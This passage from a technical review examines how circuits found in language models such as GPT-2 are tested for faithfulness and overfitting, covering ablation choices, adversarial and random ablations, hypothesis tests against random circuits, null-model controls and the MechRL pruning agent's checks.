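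The paper reports that many of the worst sentences involve a kiss or a necklace. It suggests that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts, and gives further evidence in an appendix. The ten worst pairs alone are weak support for this, since four involve a basketball and the four with a kiss all use the sentence about Erica and Justin. In all ten pairs, the right answer is a woman's name and the names in the substitute prompt are all men's. If some component outside the circuit carries the gender of the names, an all-male substitute would push the output away from the right answer. Varying gender and object separately could distinguish between these explanations.

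The sizes of the worst scores may also be unreliable. In two of the ten pairs, the circuit and the model have the same top answer, but the listed divergence is above 13. The top answer among roughly 50,000 tokens must have a probability of at least 1 in 50,000, so the divergence should be at most about 11 when the model is nearly certain of that answer. The scores and the listed answers therefore seem to come from different calculations. In the other eight pairs, the circuit clearly fails, whatever the exact scores.

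The circuit for completing a later year did much better. Its top answer matched the model's in all ten of its worst cases. It did worst on these cases because they combine a late year such as 1694, after which few completions are valid, with a substitute year ending in 01, after which nearly all are.

A sample can bound common failures but not the worst possible one. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate how many prompts a researcher needs. If 1,049 independent pairs are sorted by divergence, there is a 95% probability that no more than 1% of all such pairs diverge more than the value 99.5% of the way up the list. But a failure that occurs once in ten million pairs has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million independent ones. An optimizer that rewrote the prompts to make the circuit fail would be a harder test than sampling.

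The results show that a good average can hide failures even when researchers have traced a circuit head by head. They are not evidence against mask learning in particular, since all three circuits were made by hand.

### Changing the ablation

A circuit can also overfit the ablation by relying on the signals that the search happened to substitute. Miller and colleagues measured how much a fixed circuit's score, its logit difference as a percentage of the full model's, depends on how the ablation is done. They used the hand-made circuit for identifying indirect objects, which scored 87% in its original evaluation. That evaluation replaced whole heads with their average output at each token position.

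| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Use signals from one other prompt instead of averages | Lower, but significantly so only for whole heads |
| Ignore token positions | Lower |
| Average over more reference prompts | Higher |
| Use only sentences that name the giver first | Higher than with the recipient first |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

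The same circuit could score above 100% or below 0%, depending on the combination. Ablating edges at specific token positions matches the published explanation most closely, and it gave a median score well above 100%.

An example shows the arithmetic behind the last row. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1.5. Both average 2.25, so the first method gives 100%. Calculated separately for each prompt, the circuit recovers 75% and 300%, which average 187.5%. You can't tell from either the 100% or the 187.5% that the circuit is off by one logit on each prompt.

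The scores for individual prompts also varied widely, with some outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues find this concerning and think a good circuit should have low variance across prompts. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* argues that the variation is mostly harmless, because extreme scores often come from how the score is defined and not from a defect in the circuit. The example supports this for percentages, since a small logit difference in the denominator turns a modest error into a huge percentage. But a circuit that answers "them" when the model answers "Erica" has still failed to reproduce the model's behavior on that prompt.

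A lower score under a new ablation doesn't always mean that the search overfitted, because the correct circuit may depend on the ablation. Miller and colleagues show this with the compiled Tracr network that outputs the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. One edge in this network carries only token positions, which are the same for every prompt. Replacing its signal with the signal from another prompt changes nothing, so the correct circuit leaves the edge out. Replacing the signal with zero removes the positions, so the correct circuit has to include the edge.

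Earlier work ran circuit searches that replaced activations with those from other prompts, but judged the results against the circuit that is correct for zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation for both, a gradient method, a mask learner and ACDC all recovered the circuits of two compiled networks perfectly. The mask learner's earlier errors on these networks therefore came from the mismatched reference circuit, not from overfitting.

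The most informative test switches to a different ablation that removes the same information. For example, replacing activations with their average over sentences with unrelated names, or with activations from one such sentence, removes the information about which name repeats but keeps the grammar. A circuit that works under only one of these ablations probably depends on incidental features of the replacement values. A drop in faithfulness under zero ablation is harder to interpret, because zeroing also removes the grammar.

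### Random and hostile ablations

These tests all ablate every excluded part completely, which a search can exploit by choosing what to exclude. Suppose five components each raise a model's margin for "is" by 1 and five others each lower it by 1, so the intact model has no preference. A search that rewards "is" can keep the first five and remove the rest, which gives a margin of 5. The circuit has this margin only because the other five are completely ablated.

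Partly restoring the excluded parts exposes this. If the test multiplies each of the five removed components by its own random number between 0 and 1, they lower the margin by 2.5 on average, and restoring them completely brings it back to 0. If the excluded parts didn't matter, the margin would stay the same however much of each one the test restored. A search that uses a new random draw at every step can't settle on a solution that works only when one exact combination of components is removed.

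Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, use random ablation to split a network into its mechanisms. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces and train a small function for each piece to predict how much the network needs it on the current input. The prediction g lies between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies each piece by

m = g + (1 − g) · r

where r is a new random number between 0 and 1. A piece with g = 1 always stays whole. A piece with g = 0 can end up anywhere between absent and intact. The loss compares the network's output under these random masks with its original output, and a penalty pushes every g towards 0. The search therefore gains by calling a piece unnecessary, but pays if the output changes when some of the unnecessary pieces are present and others are not.

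Bushnaq and colleagues' method needed only one random draw per training step and recovered the known mechanisms of several toy models, but they had not yet scaled it up to language models. The method selects the pieces that matter for each input separately, whereas a circuit search usually picks one set of edges for a whole task.

Random ablation can also reject reasonable circuits. In the three-component example, A and C each add 2 to the margin on the search prompts and D subtracts 2. If the test restores random subsets of the components a circuit leaves out, both {A} and {C} get margins of 2, 4, 0 or 2, depending on the subset. Only the full network always has a margin of 2. The test correctly detects that {A} leaves out two active components, but, as before, only the new type of prompt gives a reason to prefer {A} to {C}.

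An adversarial test replaces the random draw with a search for the combination that does the most damage. The greedy search that Wang and colleagues used to test completeness was adversarial in this way, although it removed heads from inside the circuit. An adversarial choice can do much more damage than a random one. Suppose a circuit has a margin of 2 and leaves out 100 components, half of which each add 0.1 to the margin and half of which each subtract 0.1. Restoring a random half of them typically changes the margin by about 0.5. Restoring only the 50 that subtract lowers it by 5, to −3, which flips the answer.

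Those 100 components cancel in the intact model, and it would be unreasonable to demand that an explanation include them all. A large network has many components with small, unrelated effects, so an unrestricted adversary could probably break any circuit smaller than the whole model. The test would then reject good and bad circuits alike. One can restrict the adversary in several ways:

- It may restore or remove only a limited number of components.
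- It has to use one choice for all prompts, so that it can't exploit the quirks of each sentence.
- It has to treat components that normally cancel as a group.
- It may use only signals that the network produces on ordinary prompts.

Each restriction on the adversary also makes it easier for an imitating circuit to pass. For example, if the adversary may change only a few components, a circuit that relies on the small effects of removing hundreds of components can still pass. The result of an adversarial test therefore means little unless it is reported with what the adversary could do.

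### Combining the tests

Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, collect several of these tests in a software library called CircuitKIT. It reports six results for each circuit:

1. **Causal patching:** faithfulness when the excluded edges carry signals from an altered prompt.
2. **Ablation:** faithfulness when zeros or averages replace the excluded components.
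3. **Stability:** how similar the circuits from two different samples are, in their edges or components and in the ranking of their scores.
4. **Robustness:** how much of the patching score remains after changes such as a paraphrase or an irrelevant extra sentence.
5. **Baseline comparison:** whether the circuit beats random circuits of the same size.
6. **Generalization:** the circuit's faithfulness on a related task, divided by its faithfulness on the original one.

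Reporting these separately makes it harder for one good score to hide a bad one. But none of the six involves searching for the worst prompts or for combinations of excluded parts that make the circuit fail, so a circuit with rare, severe failures could score well on all of them.

When a researcher has to choose between circuits, it helps to have a single number that counts overfitting against a circuit. One simple way is to take the held-out score and subtract the drop from the search score:

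penalized score = H − max(0, S − H)

where S is the score on the search data and H is the score on the held-out test. The table applies this to four invented circuits and compares it with the ratio H / S, which is how CircuitKIT measures generalization. The penalized score is only an illustration and not an established measure.

| Invented circuit | Search score | Held-out score | Penalized score | Ratio |
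|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitted | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Consistent | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Strong but uneven | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Poor everywhere | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The poor circuit gets a perfect ratio because the ratio measures only how much of the original score survives. The penalized score avoids this problem. It also ranks the consistent circuit above the uneven one, although the uneven one did slightly better on the held-out test. This ranking makes sense only if a large gap is a sign that the circuit will fail on new prompts. That is plausible, but checking it would require a third set of prompts.

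Replacing a faithfulness score f with 1 − |1 − f| before comparing scores avoids rewarding circuits that outperform the model. For example, a score of 1.14 becomes 0.86.

### When the held-out test becomes the target

A held-out test no longer gives an unbiased score once researchers use it to choose circuits. If a researcher runs 50 searches and keeps the circuit with the best held-out score, noise inflates that score, even though none of the searches used the held-out prompts.

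Another weakness of the penalized score is that a search can improve it by doing worse on the search prompts. If the overfitted circuit in the table scored only 0.60 on its search prompts, the gap would disappear and its penalized score would rise from 0.25 to 0.60, with no improvement on new prompts.

When a circuit fails to transfer to a new type of prompt, adding those prompts to the search can merge two circuits into one, and a high faithfulness score may not reveal the merger. Rai and colleagues searched for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B using a mix of prompts from two unrelated tasks, addition and entity binding. The mixed circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as good as the circuits found on each task alone. Those separate circuits scored close to zero on each other's tasks. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 15% appeared only in the addition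 circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, 28% in both and 2% in neither.

Rai and colleagues propose sorting the prompts into groups before the search, according to which edges matter for each prompt, and finding a circuit for each group. For the seven pairs of variants that had failed to transfer in either direction, sorting mostly kept the two variants apart. Different circuits clearly covered different variants in four of these pairs, compared with two when the groups were random. For the other pairs, sorting was not consistently better than random grouping.

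Worst-case tests face the same difficulty. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest building their measure into circuit searches. They expect this to give more robust circuits but had not yet tried it. A search trained against a fixed list of bad prompts can overfit to that list. An adversary that looks for new failures after every update makes overfitting harder, but it protects only against the failures it can find.

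A researcher who uses any of these tests during the search therefore needs to save another for the end. Fresh prompts of the same type as the earlier tests will reveal only selection noise, so the final test should include a type of prompt that played no part in choosing the circuit. Researchers can derive one from their explanation of the circuit, as Gao and colleagues did when they predicted from the bracket-counting circuit that the intact model would make mistakes on long lists. The researcher has to write down the prediction before anyone runs the model on those prompts, because otherwise the explanation can be adjusted to fit the result.

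## Statistical tests against random circuits and random networks

A faithfulness of 0.86 is hard to interpret without knowing what score to expect from a circuit that explains nothing. Researchers have estimated this baseline in two ways. One is to score random circuits from the same model, which tests whether the chosen components matter more than others. The other is to run the same search method on networks that lack the mechanism, which shows how high a score the method reaches anyway. Mask learning needs the second test, because almost any circuit optimized by a search will beat random ones.

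### Three strict tests of published circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turns three expectations about circuits into statistical tests. A circuit should do the task as well as the model does (preservation), the model should lose the ability without the circuit (localization), and the circuit should contain no unnecessary edges (minimality). Each test has a null hypothesis, an assumption that the researcher rejects only if the data would be very unlikely if it were true.

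The test of preservation counts the prompts on which the circuit scores higher than the full model. The null hypothesis is that this happens on between 40% and 60% of prompts, as it would if neither were better. The test of localization removes the circuit and scores the remaining network. The null hypothesis is that this score is independent of the full model's score on the same prompt. If the two scores rise and fall together, some information about the task has survived the removal.

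To test minimality, they first measure how much the score changes when a useless edge is removed. They add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new edges and record the change, repeating this at least 1,000 times. The null hypothesis for an edge of the original circuit is that removing it changes the score more than removing one of these added edges does, at least 90% of the time. The circuit fails if this hypothesis is rejected for even one edge, after correcting for testing many edges.

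They applied the tests to six circuits. Two come from compiled Tracr networks, where the true circuit is known. The induction circuit continues a repeated sequence in a two-layer model, and the docstring circuit completes the documentation of a Python function in a four-layer one. The other two, both in GPT-2 small, identify indirect objects and predict later years.

| Circuit | Preservation | Localization | Minimality | Prompts where the circuit beats the model |
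|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled networks | Pass | Pass | Pass | Always tied |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass | 3% |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Unclear | 10% |
| Indirect objects | Fail | Fail | Fail | 24% |
| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail | 7% |

It is unclear whether the docstring circuit passes the minimality test. Shi and colleagues list it as passing in their main text but as failing in their appendix, where they report that fewer than half of its edges differ significantly from random ones.

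Failing the preservation test is less serious than it looks, because the test measures how often the circuit outscores the model, not by how much. A circuit that scores 0.01 below the model on every prompt fails, while one that scores 3 above it on half the prompts and 3 below on the other half passes, although it is a much worse copy.

A circuit also passes the preservation and localization tests when the data are too weak to reject the null hypothesis. If a circuit beats the model on 20% of 10 prompts, the preservation test gives a p-value of 0.18, so the circuit passes. With 100 prompts, the p-value is far below 0.001 and the circuit fails. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often these tests miss a real difference. A pass is therefore informative only if the researcher also reports the number of prompts.

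When Shi and colleagues removed the least important edges first, the later-year circuit kept its faithfulness with about half of its edges gone, and the indirect-object circuit with about 20% gone. Published circuits therefore contain many edges that aren't needed to keep this score, which is another reason not to treat them as the exact answer a search should find.

### Comparing a circuit with random ones

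Shi and colleagues call the three tests idealized and offer two looser ones that use random circuits. They build each random circuit by adding random walks between the input and the output until it has the required number of edges.

The null hypothesis of the sufficiency test is that the published circuit beats fewer than 90% of random circuits on faithfulness. To reject it at the usual 5% threshold with 100 random circuits, the published circuit has to beat at least 96 of them. Of the four non-compiled circuits, the ones for indirect objects and later years were significantly more faithful than even random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. The other two beat random circuits with 30% of the edges.

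The test of partial necessity checks whether removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size. All four circuits passed when the random edges came from outside the circuit being tested, but the docstring circuit failed when they came from anywhere in the model.

This test also gave an odd result on the indirect-object and later-year tasks. Replacing every signal in the model with signals from an altered prompt did less damage than replacing only the circuit's signals. This could happen if the full replacement leaves a neutral output while the partial one leaves a mixture that favours the wrong answer. For example, if the model favours the right answer by a margin of 3, the full replacement might reduce the margin to 0 and the partial one to −1. The pattern disappeared under zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that removing a circuit is not enough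 to judge its quality, especially when its signals are replaced with those from altered prompts.

Random circuits are a very weak baseline for a circuit found by search. Suppose a task needs five particular edges, and circuits keep 3% of all edges. A random circuit contains all five about once in 40 million draws, so any circuit that has them will beat 100 random ones, whatever else it contains and however it uses them. Even a search that only draws 1,000 random circuits and keeps the most faithful will find one that beats about 99.9% of further random circuits on the same prompts. This would hold even in a network that had never learned the task, provided that the circuits differ in their scores.

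A mask learner selects much more strongly than this. The supermasks that classify digits in untrained networks would easily pass a sufficiency test, and Drori's 30-node circuit for a task the model doesn't do presumably would too. Beating random circuits shows that the score depends on which edges are chosen, but not whether that dependence comes from the model's mechanism or from the search.

Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, applied the sufficiency test to circuits found by a program. Their method estimates how much each attention head contributes to later heads and to the output, then drops heads whose removal improves the circuit's score. The most faithful circuit for each task was more faithful than at least 80% of random circuits with up to about 60% of the model's size. They conclude that the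 faithfulness is not due to chance. But the program had already chosen the heads by task score, and Hsu and colleagues had chosen the circuits by faithfulness, so it would be surprising if random circuits did as well.

There may also be too few comparisons. Hsu and colleagues sampled random circuits and repeated the process ten times. If that means ten random circuits, a circuit that beats only 80% of random circuits would still win all ten comparisons 11% of the time, so even ten wins would not reach the 5% threshold.

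A better control is a set of edges that was also selected by a search. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models represent whether something is alive, uses this kind of control to test necessity. It compares removing the 20 edges that EAP-IG ranks highest with removing 20 others from ranks 21 to 200, using both the most damaging of 100 such samples and the most damaging block of 20 consecutive ranks. Neither was as damaging as removing the top 20 in any of the models tested. Because each control was the most damaging of up to 100 candidates, this result is much more convincing than a comparison with the average random set. Geng and colleagues' comparison of pairs of found circuits is a similarly strict test of faithfulness.

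### Running the search where there is nothing to find

In 2009, neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time falsely detected brain activity that predicted the emotions in the photographs, because it tested thousands of locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" for the same failure in interpretability, where a full analysis still returns an explanation for a system known to contain no relevant mechanism.

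The remedy is to run the same method on null models, which are networks altered so that they can't contain the mechanism, and compare the scores. Different kinds of null model test different things. The table applies the paper's list to circuit search.

| Null model | What stays intact | What a high score on it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | The architecture | The search can build the task from raw weights |
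| Some layers reset | The embeddings and the other layers | The reset layers are not needed for the score |
| One layer's activations rotated at random | The activations' sizes and the angles between them | The score does not depend on how later layers read that layer |
| An early training checkpoint | What the network learned first | The score does not depend on later training |
| Shuffled labels | The whole trained network | The search can connect trained parts to arbitrary answers |

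Which imitations the test can detect depends on the null model. Cao and colleagues' resets of BERT belong to the first two rows, so they miss imitations built from trained parts. Shuffled labels are the best control for those imitations because only they leave all the trained parts in place. Drori's nonsense task is close to a shuffled-label control, although its labels followed a consistent rule.

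Conmy and colleagues had already built a null model for circuit search by shuffling the heads' query, key and value matrices within each layer, along with the MLPs' constant terms. This breaks the computation but leaves many statistics of the activations unchanged. Since even an empty circuit can look faithful to a random network, they measured how close the masked null network came to the original trained network. The search methods did worse on the null networks than on the trained ones, as they should.

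### From null scores to a p-value

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this comparison into a test. The researcher runs the whole method on B null models and computes

p = (1 + number of null scores at or above the observed one) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 99 random networks score at least as high as the trained one, p = (1 + 3) / (99 + 1) = 0.04. The formula adds 1 to the top and bottom because it counts the trained network as one of the 100 networks. If training made no difference to the score, the trained network would be equally likely to take any rank, so it would have a 4% chance of ranking in the top four.

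The formula is valid for any B, but a small B limits how low p can go. With one random network, p can't fall below 0.5, however large the gap between the two scores. With 20 networks the minimum is 0.048, and with 100 it is 0.0099.

For a mask learner, "the whole method" includes tuning the search, which Lepori and colleagues did only for their trained networks. A fair test tunes the search in the same way for every null network. The null scores then include the effect of selection, so a mask no longer passes merely because it was optimized.

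Testing against null networks can take a lot of compute, because a mask search has to start again on each one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that null models take little compute, since many analyses need only one more pass through the network. Edge Pruning took 46 minutes per search on the indirect-object task with 200 prompts, so 99 null networks would take about three days. The CodeLlama search took 35 hours on 32 GPUs, so even 20 null networks would occupy the same GPUs for about a month.

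Faithfulness may also be the wrong score to compare. Drori's search also reached a low loss on the nonsense task, but it needed more nodes. A search that can always reach its target would get the same score on the real task and on every null model. The size of the smallest circuit that reaches a fixed loss is more informative. If the real labels need 10 nodes and each of 99 shuffled sets of labels needs at least 25, then p = 0.01, and we can conclude that the network is better prepared for the real task than for arbitrary ones. This still doesn't show that the 10 nodes compute the answer as the intact model does.

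Three experiments in the paper show how much a result can depend on the baseline. They use probes, which are small classifiers or regressions fitted to predict something from a network's activations, and compare each trained model with 100 randomized ones.

- **Sentiment of film reviews, BERT.** Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing. On no layer were they distinguishable from probes on random networks.
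- **Parts of speech, BERT.** Only the middle layers did significantly better than random networks.
- **Locations of places, a small Pythia model.** The null models kept the trained embeddings. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. After the random layers, this fell to about 38%, and the trained model's final layers were clearly better.

The sentiment result would have been a false discovery if the researcher had compared the probe only with guessing. These experiments test probes, not circuits, and a mask has more freedom to build a computation than a probe, which only reads activations.

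### What a low p-value leaves open

The paper calls correcting these artifacts "a low bar". A circuit that passes the test is better than what the same method finds in a random network, but passing doesn't show that it is the right circuit. The paper distinguishes several reasons an explanation can be wrong, two of which are especially relevant here.

Estimation error is variation from limited data, random seeds and search settings, or from failing to correct for multiple tests. More prompts and repeated searches reduce it. Non-identifiability means several incompatible explanations fit equally well. It would remain even with unlimited prompts, as in one XOR network with 85 perfect circuits.

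In a small example, a network has an input X that is 0 or 1 and two nodes, E and F, that each copy X. The output is 1 if either node is 1. Under zero ablation, the circuits {E}, {F} and {E, F} all reproduce the output perfectly on both possible inputs, so testing more inputs cannot separate them.

A preference for small circuits makes the result worse because it rules out {E, F}, the only circuit that describes the whole network, and leaves {E} and {F}. These two are symmetric, so no criterion that treats the nodes alike can choose between them. Either would pass a null-model test, since both would do far better than circuits in a network that had never learned the task.

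Intervening on a single node in the intact network does separate them. If the experimenter sets E to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1. The circuit {F} excludes E, so it wrongly predicts 0. The same experiment on F rules out {E}, and only {E, F} predicts both results. Hanna and colleagues similarly argue that many circuits may reach a given faithfulness, but a circuit that is both faithful and complete should be relatively unique.

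When one explanation fits the network exactly, adding interventions to the test can only shrink the set of explanations that survive. In a large network, however, nobody knows beforehand which interventions will separate the alternatives. Until researchers find them, the example supports only the conclusion that either node is enough, and the paper recommends reporting all surviving explanations instead of one. For mask learning, this would mean publishing the circuits from several random seeds together with the cases where they disagree.

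### MechRL's three checks

In *MechRL*, a reinforcement-learning agent removes edges from GPT-2 small. It is rewarded for making the circuit smaller and heavily penalized when faithfulness falls below a target. The agent optimizes differently from mask learning but has the same incentive to exploit the score. The paper runs three checks on each circuit to rule out reward hacking.

1. **Recovery:** the circuit contains the components that researchers had already identified for the behaviour.
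2. **Necessity:** the behaviour collapses when the circuit is removed from the full model.
3. **Specificity:** a random circuit of the same size is not faithful.

The agent trained on variants of the indirect-object, later-year and docstring tasks, then found circuits for seven new behaviours without further training. Faithfulness here is 1 for a perfect match with the model's output and 0 for the network with every edge cut.

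| New behaviour | Edges in the circuit | Faithfulness with the circuit removed | Known components recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered pronouns | 628 | 0.00 | 7 of 7 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 480 | 0.00 | 11 of 12 |
| Acronyms | 491 | 0.00 | 7 of 8 |
| Simple syllogism | 1,175 | 0.04 | 5 of 5 |
| Opposite syllogism | 779 | −0.05 | 9 of 9 |
| Capitals of countries | 753 | 0.00 | None published |
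| Multiple choice | 819 | −0.01 | 3 of 3 |

Random circuits of the same size had a faithfulness of 0.00 on all seven behaviours. The discovered circuits therefore pass all three checks, except that two components are missing and one behaviour has no published circuit.

An imitating subnetwork could easily pass the specificity check, for the same reasons that random circuits are a weak comparison. It could also pass the necessity check, as {C} in the three-component example would. The necessity check also lacks a baseline, because the paper doesn't report what happens when a random circuit of the same size is removed. The docstring circuit's failure in the partial necessity test shows that such a baseline can matter.

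Recovery is the hardest of the three checks for an imitation to pass, because the published components came from researchers, not from the reward. If the published circuit were {A}, {C} would fail but {A, C} would pass, because the check counts the known components in a circuit and ignores any others.

This weakness could be large. Each head in GPT-2 small has more than 400 edges, so 628 edges drawn at random would include about eight from each head. If a component counts as recovered when the circuit keeps at least one of its edges, a random circuit of that size would almost certainly recover any seven heads, with a faithfulness of 0.00. The agent's circuits are not random and may be concentrated on fewer components. To interpret the 7 of 7 result, we need to know what share of the other components the circuit contains, which the paper doesn't report. Checking for the published edges instead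 of the components would be an even stricter test.

Some of the paper's other results are better evidence that the agent adds something. The agent starts from the 3,000 edges that EAP-IG ranks highest. On nine of ten behaviours, its circuits were at least as faithful as the same number of top-ranked edges. The ranking would have left out between 30% and 50% of the agent's edges, and deleting these lowered faithfulness on nine of the ten. This compares the agent's circuits with edges chosen by the ranking instead of random ones. But it still measures faithfulness, so it shows that the agent optimizes the score better than the ranking does.

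The capitals task has no published circuit, so only the tests of necessity and specificity can be applied, and an imitation could pass both. Researchers face the same problem when they search for a circuit in a behaviour that nobody has studied.
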